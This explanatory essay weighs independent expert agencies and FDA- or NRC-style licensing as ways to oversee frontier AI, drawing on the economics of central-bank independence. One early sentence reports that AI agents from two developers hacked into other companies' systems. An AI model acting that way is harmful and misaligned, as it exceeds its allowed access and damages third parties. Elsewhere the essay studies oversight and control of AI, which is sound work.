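# Independent expert agencies as a form of public control over frontier AI

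## What an independent expert agency is

An independent agency is a public body with legal powers. Elected officials cannot simply dismiss its leaders or tell them what to do. Central banks are a familiar example. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets interest rates for the United States, and the President has no legal power to order a cut. Governments have used the same form to regulate railways, broadcasting, stock markets and nuclear reactors. An expert agency of this kind employs specialists and decides technical questions with some protection from electoral pressure.

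Proposals to put artificial intelligence under a dedicated agency go back at least to 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group. By September 2026, the White House faced growing scrutiny over the risks of advanced AI because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had disclosed that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

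The American version of the independent agency dates from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate railways. The ICC was weak for its first two decades, until Congress greatly enlarged its powers in 1906. Congress then copied the model for the Fed in 1913, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934. This history comes from *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023), a Congressional Research Service survey. The ICC was independent some seventeen years before it had much power, and independence and power still don't always go together in the agencies that people hold up as models for AI.

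In American usage, an "independent" agency can be one outside the cabinet departments or one with real autonomy from the President and party politics. The Small Business Administration is outside the cabinet departments but generally follows the President's priorities. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates banks, has real autonomy even though it is part of the Treasury. The argument about AI concerns autonomy.

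### The chain of delegation

Delegation is the grant of decision-making power by one party, the principal, to another, the agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. When a homeowner hires a lawyer to handle a sale, the homeowner is the principal and the lawyer is the agent. Public regulation involves a series of delegations. Voters elect a legislature. The legislature lacks the time and knowledge to decide how thick a reactor's containment wall should be, so it passes a statute that creates an agency to make such decisions. The agency writes rules and issues licences, and the company that runs the reactor has to comply.

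The legislature is thus both the voters' agent and the agency's principal. The company at the end of the chain never agreed to act for the public, so the agency needs powers to compel it, such as the power to inspect it, fine it or withdraw its licence.

A mandate is the legal statement of what the agency must achieve and what it may do. Congress has written the Fed's goals, full employment and stable prices, into statute, and the Fed chooses the policies and tools that will best achieve them. Mandates range from narrow requirements, such as keeping a named chemical in drinking water below a fixed level, to broad ones, such as "protect public safety," that leave the agency to decide nearly everything.

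Agents usually know more about the work than their principals do, and they may want something different. The main remedy is accountability, which is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. The chair of the Fed, for example, testifies before committees of Congress, which can rewrite the Fed's statute. Congress can also demand reports, order audits, refuse to confirm nominees and overturn individual rules under the Congressional Review Act. Courts can strike down an agency's action if the agency exceeded its statutory authority or skipped a required procedure.

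Capture occurs when a regulator comes to favor the interests of those it regulates over the public's. For example, an inspector might overlook a fault at a plant because she hopes to get a job there.

Insulation refers to the devices, such as fixed terms of office, that distance an agency from elected officials. Insulating an agency from politicians does not also insulate it from industry, and the Congressional Research Service warns that an agency less exposed to partisan influence may give the companies it regulates more influence than they would otherwise have. Nearly all the devices described below limit the influence of politicians.

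### The devices of insulation

A politician who dislikes an agency's decisions can give it orders, replace its leaders, cut its funding or delay its paperwork. Agency designers have tried to prevent each of these.

Placing the agency outside any department removes the supervision of a cabinet secretary. Congress first put the ICC inside the Department of the Interior, where many administrative matters, including hiring, salaries and spending, needed the Secretary's approval. It moved the commission out in 1889. A sufficiently explicit statute can also protect an agency inside a department from such supervision. For example, the law forbids the Treasury Secretary to delay or prevent the Comptroller's rules, or to intervene in the Comptroller's cases unless another law specifically allows it.

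A board of several members protects against pressure on one person. A single director is more likely to share the views of the President who chose him, and a President who wants a different decision has to change only one person's mind. But a board makes it less clear who is answerable, and its members can fight over who runs it. In late 2021, three board members of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, asserted that a majority could put business to a vote without the chair's consent. The chair rejected this and eventually resigned, and the Justice Department later sided with the majority's reading.

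Limits on party membership stop a President from filling every seat with allies. The early commissions allowed no more than three members from one party, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Is Coming for US Independent Regulators*. Among the federal financial regulators with boards, only the Fed has no party limit.

Fixed and staggered terms weaken the link between an election and a change of policy, by an amount that depends on the length of the term. The Fed has seven governors serving fourteen-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a President who serves four years fills two of the seven seats on schedule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has five commissioners serving five-year terms. One term ends each year, so a President can appoint a majority by the middle of the third year. Early resignations let a President fill seats sooner at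 both agencies. Fed governors cannot serve a second full term, which removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment.

For-cause removal means that the President can dismiss an official only for misconduct or neglect, usually worded in statute as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It protects officials from being dismissed over a policy disagreement, and lawyers have long treated it as the core of legal independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the FTC. The ruling probably reaches most similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court upheld the protection for the Fed on the same day.

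Separate funding helps protect an agency from threats to cut its budget. The Fed and several other bank regulators set their own budgets and pay for them from fees or other revenue, while the Securities and Exchange Commission has to ask Congress for its money. Separate funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the President, and it removes one of legislators' strongest ways to hold the agency to account.

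Procedural rules can also protect an agency's independence. Some agencies can bring their own lawsuits, so the Justice Department cannot quietly drop a case. Independent agencies were also long exempt from having their draft rules reviewed by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that requires a cost-benefit analysis of major regulations. That exemption came from an executive order, and President Trump withdrew most of it with another in February 2025.

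Few agencies have all of these features. *Appendix A. Statutory Characteristics of Multi-Member Bodies with Fixed Terms* (2023), which tabulates them across federal bodies, lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission as having every feature it tracks except self-funding. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has staggered terms and party balance but no explicit for-cause clause. Federal law has no general definition of an independent agency that would settle which combination is enough. Independence from the President also depends partly on factors outside statute. The Congressional Research Service lists tradition and agency culture alongside the legal features, and a commissioner with every legal protection can still choose to follow the President's wishes.

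### Three agencies, three legal forms

People often cite three American agencies as models for overseeing AI: the Federal Reserve, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold.

| | Federal Reserve | NRC | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Outside any department | Outside any department | Inside the Department of Health and Human Services |
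| Who appoints | President, with Senate consent: seven governors, 14-year terms | President, with Senate consent: five commissioners, five-year terms, at most three from one party | President, with Senate consent: one commissioner, no fixed term |
| Who can dismiss | President, only for cause | President; the for-cause limit in the statute probably no longer binds | President, at any time and for any reason |
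| Who funds | The Fed itself, from interest on its securities and from fees | Congress, which recovers most of the money through fees on licence holders | Congress, plus fees from companies whose products the agency reviews |
| What it decides | Interest rates; bank regulation | Licences to build and run reactors; nuclear safety rules | Whether drugs and higher-risk medical devices may go on sale; food safety rules |

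The FDA has never been legally independent. The statute gives the power to approve drugs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates it to the FDA's commissioner and can take a decision back. In December 2011, Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, who had concluded that the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step was safe to sell without a prescription to buyers of any age. Custom and the agency's scientific reputation have kept such interventions rare, but the law still allows them.

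The FDA does have strong power over products. A company may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it, and the company must supply the evidence. The AI Now Institute sees this as the model's appeal for AI, since companies would have to examine their systems for harm before public release rather than after. It also warns that approval could become box-ticking and invite regulatory capture.

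The Fed is almost the reverse. It has the most legal distance from politics of the three, and its best-known decisions set an interest rate that affects the whole economy rather than grant permission to applicants. Congress meant the NRC to have both a licensing power and a commission whose members are protected from removal, though that protection is now doubtful. An agency can have either feature without the other, so a legislator who asks for an "FDA for AI" is asking for a licensing power, while one who wants a central bank for AI is asking for distance from politics.

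### Frontier models and the decisions about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a journey, whereas older systems did a single task. Because the definition of a frontier model moves with the technology, lawmakers look for something they can measure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, covers any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of the bill's sponsor, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it measures computation rather than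 ability, so better training methods can produce a dangerous model that falls below it.

An agency with authority over these models could take several kinds of decision. The mildest is to set standards, such as requiring developers to be able to shut a model down or to protect its files from theft. The next is to test models. Government staff or licensed auditors give a model tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and record how far it gets. A test alone changes nothing, but it produces a finding that other specialists can try to repeat.

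Blocking a model's release would resemble the FDA's decision not to approve a drug. The agency would have to judge whether the model's benefits justify its risks, and people who agree on every test result can still disagree about that. Halting a training run goes further, because it stops work before there is a product. The nearest equivalent is an NRC order to shut down a reactor. The argument for this power is that a model can be dangerous before release, because thieves can copy it and its developer can use it internally.

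The Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman. In July 2026, Lieu introduced a bill to require a shutdown capability. A newer idea is to limit how fast models' capabilities grow, and one bill would let the government impose such limits on companies, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

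In December 2026 neither the United States, the European Union nor Britain had an independent agency for frontier AI. In Washington the executive oversees it through a "Super Intelligence Force", which is led by the Director of National Intelligence and includes the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The companies' part in this is a voluntary accord with six signatories (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trahan has called federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Yet Hashim and colleagues note that the three main bills, including hers, would all place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the President can dismiss at will. The EU's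 AI Office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The four competing positions on what should come next are to insulate the regulator from politics, give it the power to license models, leave the decisions with elected officials, or delegate them to a private standards body under government supervision.

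## The case for insulating regulators from politics

Two main arguments support insulating regulators from politics. The first is that governments break promises they would do better to keep, and their promises are more believable when the decision belongs to someone they cannot give orders to. The second is that voters cannot always tell a good answer to a technical question from a popular one, which tempts elected officials to give the popular one. Economists developed both arguments for central banks, courts and public utilities long before anyone applied them to AI.

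### Why governments break good promises

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but would pay for dams and levees once the houses stood. If it announces that it will never build the dams, people will ignore the announcement and build houses anyway, because they know it will act when families face a flood. The government then builds the dams. Each party acts sensibly at each step, yet the country ends up with houses in a bad place and a bill for protecting them. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both.

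Patents work the same way. Once an inventor has a new product, the public gains most if anyone may copy it. If a government allowed copying after every invention, there would soon be fewer inventions, so patent law fixes the length of protection in advance.

Economists call the problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best today stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott show that this can happen even when the policymaker shares society's goals, knows the effects of every action and takes the whole future into account. People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. By tomorrow those actions lie in the past, so a policymaker who chooses the best course from then on treats them as fixed. He therefore ignores the effect his choice has already had on the behaviour of people who foresaw it.

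Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem into a short formula. If π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, the cost to society in a given period is

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a and b are positive numbers. Inflation is costly, but surprise inflation brings benefits, because it lowers unemployment for a while and shrinks the real value of government debt. In 1981 the US government owed about $1 trillion, so each extra 1% of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to it.

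If a government chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, its best choice is b/a whatever they expect, where b measures the benefit of surprise inflation and a measures the harm from inflation itself. People can work this out, so they expect b/a and there is no surprise. Society then loses b²/(2a) and gets nothing in return. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, society would lose nothing. If it promised zero inflation, won people's trust and then cheated, society would gain b²/(2a). People don't trust an unenforced promise because the government has this incentive to cheat.

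Reputation can partly substitute for a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation faces one period in which people expect high inflation again. This punishment is as large as the gain from cheating but counts for less because it comes later, so the promise isn't credible. The model's equations imply that a government that values the next period at 90% of the present one can credibly hold inflation to about 5% of the level it would otherwise choose. One that values the next period at half the present one can hold it only to about a third. A politician who may be out of office next year is closer to the second case, and long fixed terms are one way to get decision-makers who are closer to the first.

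### A strict central banker, in numbers

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a different remedy, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A simplified version of his model shows why this helps and how it can go too far.

Let x be output compared with its normal level, and let it equal unexpected inflation plus a random shock. Society's loss is

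½π² + ½(x − k)²

where k is the extra output that politicians are tempted to seek. Set k at 2, and let the shock average zero with a variance of 1. People form their expectations before the shock, and the decision-maker sets inflation after seeing it. She minimises the same loss as society except that she multiplies the output term by a weight, w. A decision-maker who shares society's priorities has a w of 1, and one who cares only about inflation has a w of 0.

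Solving her problem gives average inflation of w times k. She also offsets a share w/(1 + w) of each shock. Society's expected loss is then

½(1 + w²)(k² + σ²/(1 + w)²)

where σ² is the variance of the shock.

| Decision-maker | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's weights (w = 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
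| Moderately strict (w = 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 | 2.465 |
| Ignores output (w = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Can bind herself perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Each total includes an unavoidable loss of 2, because output cannot stay above normal when people are not surprised on average. The decision-maker with society's priorities does worst, producing inflation of 2 on average and getting no extra output in return. The moderately strict decision-maker removes about nine-tenths of the avoidable loss.

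The decision-maker who ignores output does slightly worse than the moderately strict one because she does nothing to offset shocks. Suppose a shock would lower output by one point. A decision-maker who weighs inflation and output as society does allows half a point of extra inflation, which halves the fall in output. The one who ignores output lets it fall by the full point. Because the loss from each miss is its square, two half-point misses add up to a smaller loss than one full-point miss.

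The best weight on output in this example is about 0.14, which gives a loss of 2.43. This fits Rogoff's general result that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The best weight depends on the size of the shocks. If their variance were 8 rather than 1, it would rise to about 0.41, and a decision-maker who ignored output would do no better than the politician. Insulating an official with a very narrow mandate is therefore safest where political temptation is strong and shocks are small.

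Giving a central bank a well-chosen inflation target can work better than appointing a banker who is stricter about inflation than society is. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) showed that a central bank can match a perfectly binding rule if its target is below the best inflation rate by exactly the expected overshoot, as long as unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. In the example, a banker who weighs inflation and unemployment as society does, and is told to aim for inflation of −2, would produce average inflation of zero and a loss of 2.25. The method requires a target that everyone can measure.

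### From central banks to regulators

The older explanation for independent regulators was that politicians lack the knowledge to write detailed rules, so they hire specialists. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, doubts that this is enough, since legislators write extremely detailed tax law and their committees can hire experts. Delegation also saves legislators time and lets them avoid blame, but those motives are old, and European governments rarely delegated to independent bodies until the last decades of the twentieth century.

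Majone argues that insulating regulators from politics makes policy commitments more credible. An elected government holds power for a limited time, so it gains little from policies whose benefits come after the next election, and it cannot bind its successor.

His main example is a public utility, such as a water company, that invests in pipes it cannot move or put to another use. Once the pipes are in the ground, politicians can win votes by forcing the price below the company's long-run costs. A company that expects this will invest too little. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so because cities, which had regulated utilities until then, could not promise stable rules.

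Credibility also matters between countries, because a government can coerce its own citizens but not foreign ones. Majone gives the example of an international agreement to fine industrial polluters heavily. Each national regulator would be tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the other governments would struggle to find out, so the governments have a reason to hand enforcement to a common body.

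From 1975, a company with approval for a medicine in one European Community country could ask five others to recognise it. Each had 120 days to approve or object, but decisions took much longer. Reducing the number of countries to two in 1983 did not help, because national regulators went on objecting to one another's approvals almost routinely. In 1993 the Community created the European Medicines Evaluation Agency, with a central procedure and strict deadlines. Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, called it the great success of European regulation. National governments appointed the members of its scientific committees, but the members wanted an international reputation for good science, and this made the committees more independent, as legal protection might have done elsewhere.

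### Which tasks suit unelected officials

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole compare decisions made by public vote, by elected officials, and by officials whom voters cannot remove. They call the last group judges, but the term covers any appointed official whose job does not depend on her decisions.

In the model, somebody must choose between two actions in each of two periods. One action is popular, which means the public thinks it is more likely to be right. An official knows which action is right, but she may not share the public's goals, and voters cannot tell in advance whether she does. The public scores one point for each right decision.

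Suppose there are two decisions to make, the popular action is right 55% of the time, and 80% of officials share the public's goals. If the public makes both decisions, it gets an average of 1.10 right. An unelected official gets 1.60 right. An elected official who cares above all about keeping her job gets 1.35 right, because she ignores what she knows and chooses the popular action the first time, then follows her own preference the second time. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson use the title term for the general problem that even perfectly rational voters will sometimes reward the wrong action if they are poorly informed.

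The same pressure discourages officials from learning which policy is right. An official has less reason to do difficult research if she might lose her job by acting on what she finds, and it is easier to find out what is popular.

Elections do better under other conditions. If voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the first decision was right, even an official who does not share their goals has a reason to choose well. The score then rises to 1.80, higher than the unelected official's. If the official cares more about her record than about her job, she doesn't pander, and voters can replace her when her choice makes them suspicious. With the numbers above, this gives a score of 1.62, slightly above 1.60.

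Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials suit decisions where the public is poorly informed, information is hard to acquire and feedback is slow, as well as decisions where the majority is likely to seriously harm a minority. But they would leave the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to elected officials, who are more likely to act on conviction when their place in history is at stake. They would also give unelected officials less discretion than elected ones.

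The evidence they cite shows that elections change regulators' behaviour. American states that elect their utility regulators have lower electricity prices for consumers than states that appoint them. Those lower prices could be a good bargain or a result of the underinvestment that Majone describes, so the evidence doesn't settle which system serves consumers better.

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini argue that a politician needs only enough votes to win, while a senior bureaucrat wants to look as talented as possible to professional peers and possible employers. In both cases the result depends on talent plus effort, and outsiders see only the result.

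Some tasks are hard, in the sense that some people would do them brilliantly and others badly. Outsiders learn more about talent from a good result on such a task, provided they cannot already measure talent perfectly, so the bureaucrat works harder to produce one. The politician works less hard, because whether he meets the required standard depends more on luck in his own ability, and extra effort changes his chances less. Hard technical tasks therefore favour the bureaucrat, but noisy results alone do not, since they reduce the effort of both.

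When dividing resources, a politician has reason to favor the voters he needs. If he has a cake to divide among three voters and needs two votes, he gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. A bureaucrat told to be fair gives each a third. Voters who don't know which of the three they will be prefer the bureaucrat, but only if someone can state in advance what fairness requires, since a bureaucrat who divides the cake arbitrarily may be worse than the politician. Alesina and Tabellini cite India, where one commission of officials distributes revenue to the states by fixed criteria such as poverty, and another that includes politicians makes similar transfers. A study by Stuti Khemani found the officials' transfers more consistent with the stated aims of equity.

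An earlier working-paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* also argues that politicians do better when the public's future preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or when a good decision requires coordinating several policies and compensating the losers. It argues that bureaucrats do better when time inconsistency is a problem, or when small but powerful groups have large stakes in the outcome.

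### Applying the theories to AI releases

Whether a company should release a frontier model depends partly on measurements, such as whether the model can break into a hospital's network or help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The tests are expensive, and the people who run them vary greatly in ability. Voters know little about the results, while a few developers have an enormous stake in them. According to the theories, each of these conditions is a reason to give the decision to an unelected official.

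The other part is weighing benefits against risks and choosing who should bear the risks. One release might save money for millions of businesses, put translators out of work and make hospitals easier to attack. Nobody has written down a fair way to divide those gains and losses. A legislature could compensate the translators, but an AI regulator could not. If the release were important enough, the decision would also be one that Maskin and Tirole reserve for elected officials.

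The argument for insulating regulators from politics is stronger for rare, severe risks than for frequent, visible ones. A wave of AI-assisted break-ins would show up within weeks, so voters could punish a minister who had allowed it, but a poor decision about a rare catastrophe might look fine for years.

The theories fit an arrangement in which elected officials decide what level of risk is acceptable and unelected officials decide whether a model stays within it. Alesina and Tabellini point to a British precedent in which the government chooses the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to reach it.

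### Who makes the argument for AI

In the summer of 2026, advocates of insulating regulators from politics could cite many examples of inconsistent federal policy on AI. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, described the Trump administration's record up to May in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026). The administration had proposed to penalise states that regulated AI safety, without offering any federal rules. It then suggested a vetting scheme that would block unsafe models, and soon backed away. The Pentagon removed Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it on classified networks. As his title shows, Liccardo did not conclude that AI needs a conventional regulator.

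In June 2026 the President signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were shut down the same month, with the government citing national security. Anthropic, which had seen almost none of the evidence, disputed the danger and noted that rival models could do the same things. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), the country had "no neutral way to settle" the dispute.

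A developer in this position resembles Majone's water company. It spends heavily on a model before release, and a government can then take away the product without showing why. A government can also be too lenient, as in the flood plain example. It might promise never to allow an unsafe release, then allow one just before an election because the model would please millions of voters. Companies that expect this have less reason to spend money on safety beforehand. A regulator that could resist both kinds of pressure would give developers a reason to invest in good models and make them safe.

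Ro Khanna, another Democratic congressman from California, made a related argument for an independent body in June 2026, based on public confidence, which is a separate benefit from commitment. A department that wants to buy a model, or has quarrelled with its maker, may judge the model's safety correctly and still not be believed. Whether the public would believe an independent body more readily is an empirical question, though the European drug committees suggest that a body can earn that kind of trust from specialists.

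Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office for reviewing regulations under President Obama, called for a new agency in September. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours a commission of several members and considers five a good number. He sees a good argument in principle for making it independent, "to reduce political pressures in this domain", though he mentions counterarguments without listing them. He doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow Congress to create an independent commission. The President could instead promise publicly to dismiss commissioners only for cause.

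Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the President's promise. Kydland and Prescott would expect a President to break such a promise when a commissioner becomes inconvenient. Barro and Gordon's model gives a reason not to dismiss it completely, since a President who broke it would lose some credibility, but the loss would be small near the end of his term. A statute is only a partial answer because Congress can repeal it, though repeal takes time and a public vote.

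Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that administration officials were considering an independent regulator to vet models for safety, with input from industry. By December, the government had instead set up the Super Intelligence Force inside the executive branch.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, would use the same devices inside AI companies, with the Federal Reserve as the example for the teams that check a company's own AI models. At OpenAI at that time, company leaders appointed the safety advisory group, its membership changed every year, and nothing protected members from removal. The board relied on the group for information about risks, so the chief executive controlled the people who were supposed to inform his overseers. Caputo proposes protection against removal,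 board approval of appointments and separate funding. But he also notes that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, Altman returned within days and the board was being replaced. He concludes that companies would still need outside regulation.

### How far the central bank analogy holds

Anyone can compare a central bank's inflation target with the inflation figures published each month, but AI safety has no such measure. A year without a disaster might reflect good regulation or good luck, and when a regulator refuses to approve a model, nobody finds out what harm it would have done. This weakens several parts of the theory. Svensson's solution needs a measurable target, Alesina and Tabellini assume that someone defines the bureaucrat's performance measure in advance, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes a clear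 goal one of his conditions for delegating.

Advocates can reply that elected officials could set narrower goals that outsiders can check. A statute might forbid the release of any model that can break into a specified kind of protected network without human help. The agency would test for this ability, and other specialists could repeat the test. Such a goal is measurable but captures only part of the law's purpose. An agency that cared only about the test would resemble the decision-maker who ignores output, and it might block a useful model over a minor failure or approve a dangerous one that passed.

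Errors are also harder to undo. The Federal Reserve can reverse a mistaken rate cut at a later meeting. The government could order Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and no order will recover them all. A decision to block a release is easier to reverse, though sick people may not be able to wait for a drug the model would have helped discover.

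Critics of insulation argue that irreversible decisions, because they can't be undone, should be left to officials whom voters can remove. The model behind Maskin and Tirole's advice supports this argument less than it seems to. In that model, when stakes are high and there is no feedback, elected officials make no better first decision than unelected ones. Their only advantage is that voters can replace them before the second decision, which is worth little if the first cannot be undone. The critics have a stronger argument that these decisions involve a value judgement, on which officials have no special knowledge.

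Politicians in Rogoff's model always want too much inflation, so a government knows to appoint someone who dislikes it. AI also differs from monetary policy in that political pressure can go either way. A minister may approve a risky model to keep ahead of China, or ban a safe one after a frightening news story. An agency chosen for its caution would correct the first mistake but make the second worse. Defenders of insulation can reply that long terms and protection from dismissal don't require a cautious agency, only one that doesn't change its mind because of short-term politics. This preserves the argument about predictability but gives up the calculation of how strict the agency should be.

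Kydland and Prescott argued for rules, and a rule does not need an agency, since Congress could write the limits on AI into a statute and let the courts enforce them. But a fixed rule cannot adapt to surprises. In the worked example, a rigid promise of zero inflation gives a loss of 2.5, the same as the official who ignores output. Reducing the loss to 2.25 requires a rule that specifies in advance how to respond to every shock. Nobody can write such a rule for AI, where even a computing threshold can miss a dangerous model. Large surprises are a reason to give somebody discretion, but in the economic model they are also a reason to choose a less single-minded official, which gives up some of the protection against temptation that insulation was supposed to provide.

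## The case for a licensing agency like the nuclear and drug regulators

Advocates of licensing care most about a regulator's power to stop dangerous products, which the FDA has had over new medicines since 1962 and the NRC has over reactors. A regulator can be free of political pressure and still lack this power.

### How the FDA approves a drug

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA its results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The company may begin the trial if the agency does not object within thirty days and an ethics board approves the plan.

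Drug trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA can halt the work at any point.

The company then applies for approval. FDA staff take up to sixty days to check that the application is complete, then aim to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months or a priority review in six. Doctors, chemists and statisticians go through the company's data, and the statisticians often redo its analysis. Inspectors visit the factory and some of the trial sites. The agency may ask a committee of outside experts for advice, which it can ignore. It then approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is missing.

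The FDA approves a drug for a particular use and dose, and it can attach conditions. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests to keep getting it. After approval, companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within fifteen days, and the FDA can require further trials.

Withdrawing approval is slower, because the company has a right to a hearing. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial had failed by 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020 and ended the approval in 2023. In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug at once as an "imminent hazard", as Secretary Joseph Califano did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

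### How the NRC licenses a reactor

A reactor company can ask the NRC to certify a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. A company that wanted to build a plant once had to get a construction permit first and an operating licence later, but since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together.

The application includes an analysis of how the plant would behave in an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe. NRC engineers question the applicant in writing and may run their own computer models. A standing committee of outside experts reviews the application, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing before a panel of the agency's judges. A first licence lasts forty years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months.

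A company with a combined licence must show that the plant it has built meets the criteria in the licence before it can load fuel. The NRC licensed the third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012 and found in August 2022 that it met the criteria. The operators began loading fuel that October.

The NRC also posts at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, with free access to it. Each licence sets limits on matters such as temperature and pressure. If a reactor goes outside these limits and its operators cannot bring it back within a fixed time, they must shut it down. The commission can also order a shutdown. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on shift, and the reactors stayed off for about two years.

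### Why a gate produces evidence

Nuclear and drug licensing both require the applicant to prove its case. A regulator that can only object afterwards must find the problem itself, usually in the company's own data. Under a 1938 statute, a new drug could go on sale after sixty days unless the FDA acted to stop it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

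Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to test a new model that it thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing the model would earn $100 million. If it turned out to be dangerous, the public would lose $1 billion, but lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer only $50 million. A reliable test costs $8 million.

If no license is required, the developer has no reason to buy the test, because it would release the model whatever the result. Even a dangerous model would earn it a net $50 million. An untested release is worth an average of $95 million to the developer and costs the public an average of $100 million. If a regulator refuses every model that lacks a passing result, an untested model earns nothing. The developer then pays for the test and expects to earn $82 million, and no dangerous model is released.

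Full legal liability would work equally well here. A developer that had to pay the whole $1 billion would expect no profit from an untested release and would buy the test without being required to. But a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-author Carson Ezell call this kind of system "approval regulation", which they define as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. The AI Now Institute drew a similar lesson from the FDA that year, arguing that the agency's design is as valuable for the information it produces as for the products it keeps off the market.

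### The same steps for a frontier model

| Stage | Drug | Reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first risky step | FDA has 30 days to stop human trials | Construction permit or combined licence | Permission before a very large training run, or before staff start using the model |
| Evidence | Three phases of trials | Analysis of possible accidents | Tests of hacking, weapons knowledge and unsupervised behaviour |
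| Review | FDA staff re-examine the company's data | NRC engineers, outside experts, public hearing | Agency or licensed auditors repeat the tests and try to defeat the safeguards |
| Conditions | Approved uses, warnings, restricted distribution | Operating limits | Limits on who may use the model and for what |
| Supervision | Side-effect reports, factory inspections | Resident inspectors | Incident reports, evaluators inside the company |
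| Ending permission | Withdrawal, or suspension in an emergency | Shutdown order | Order to cut off access |

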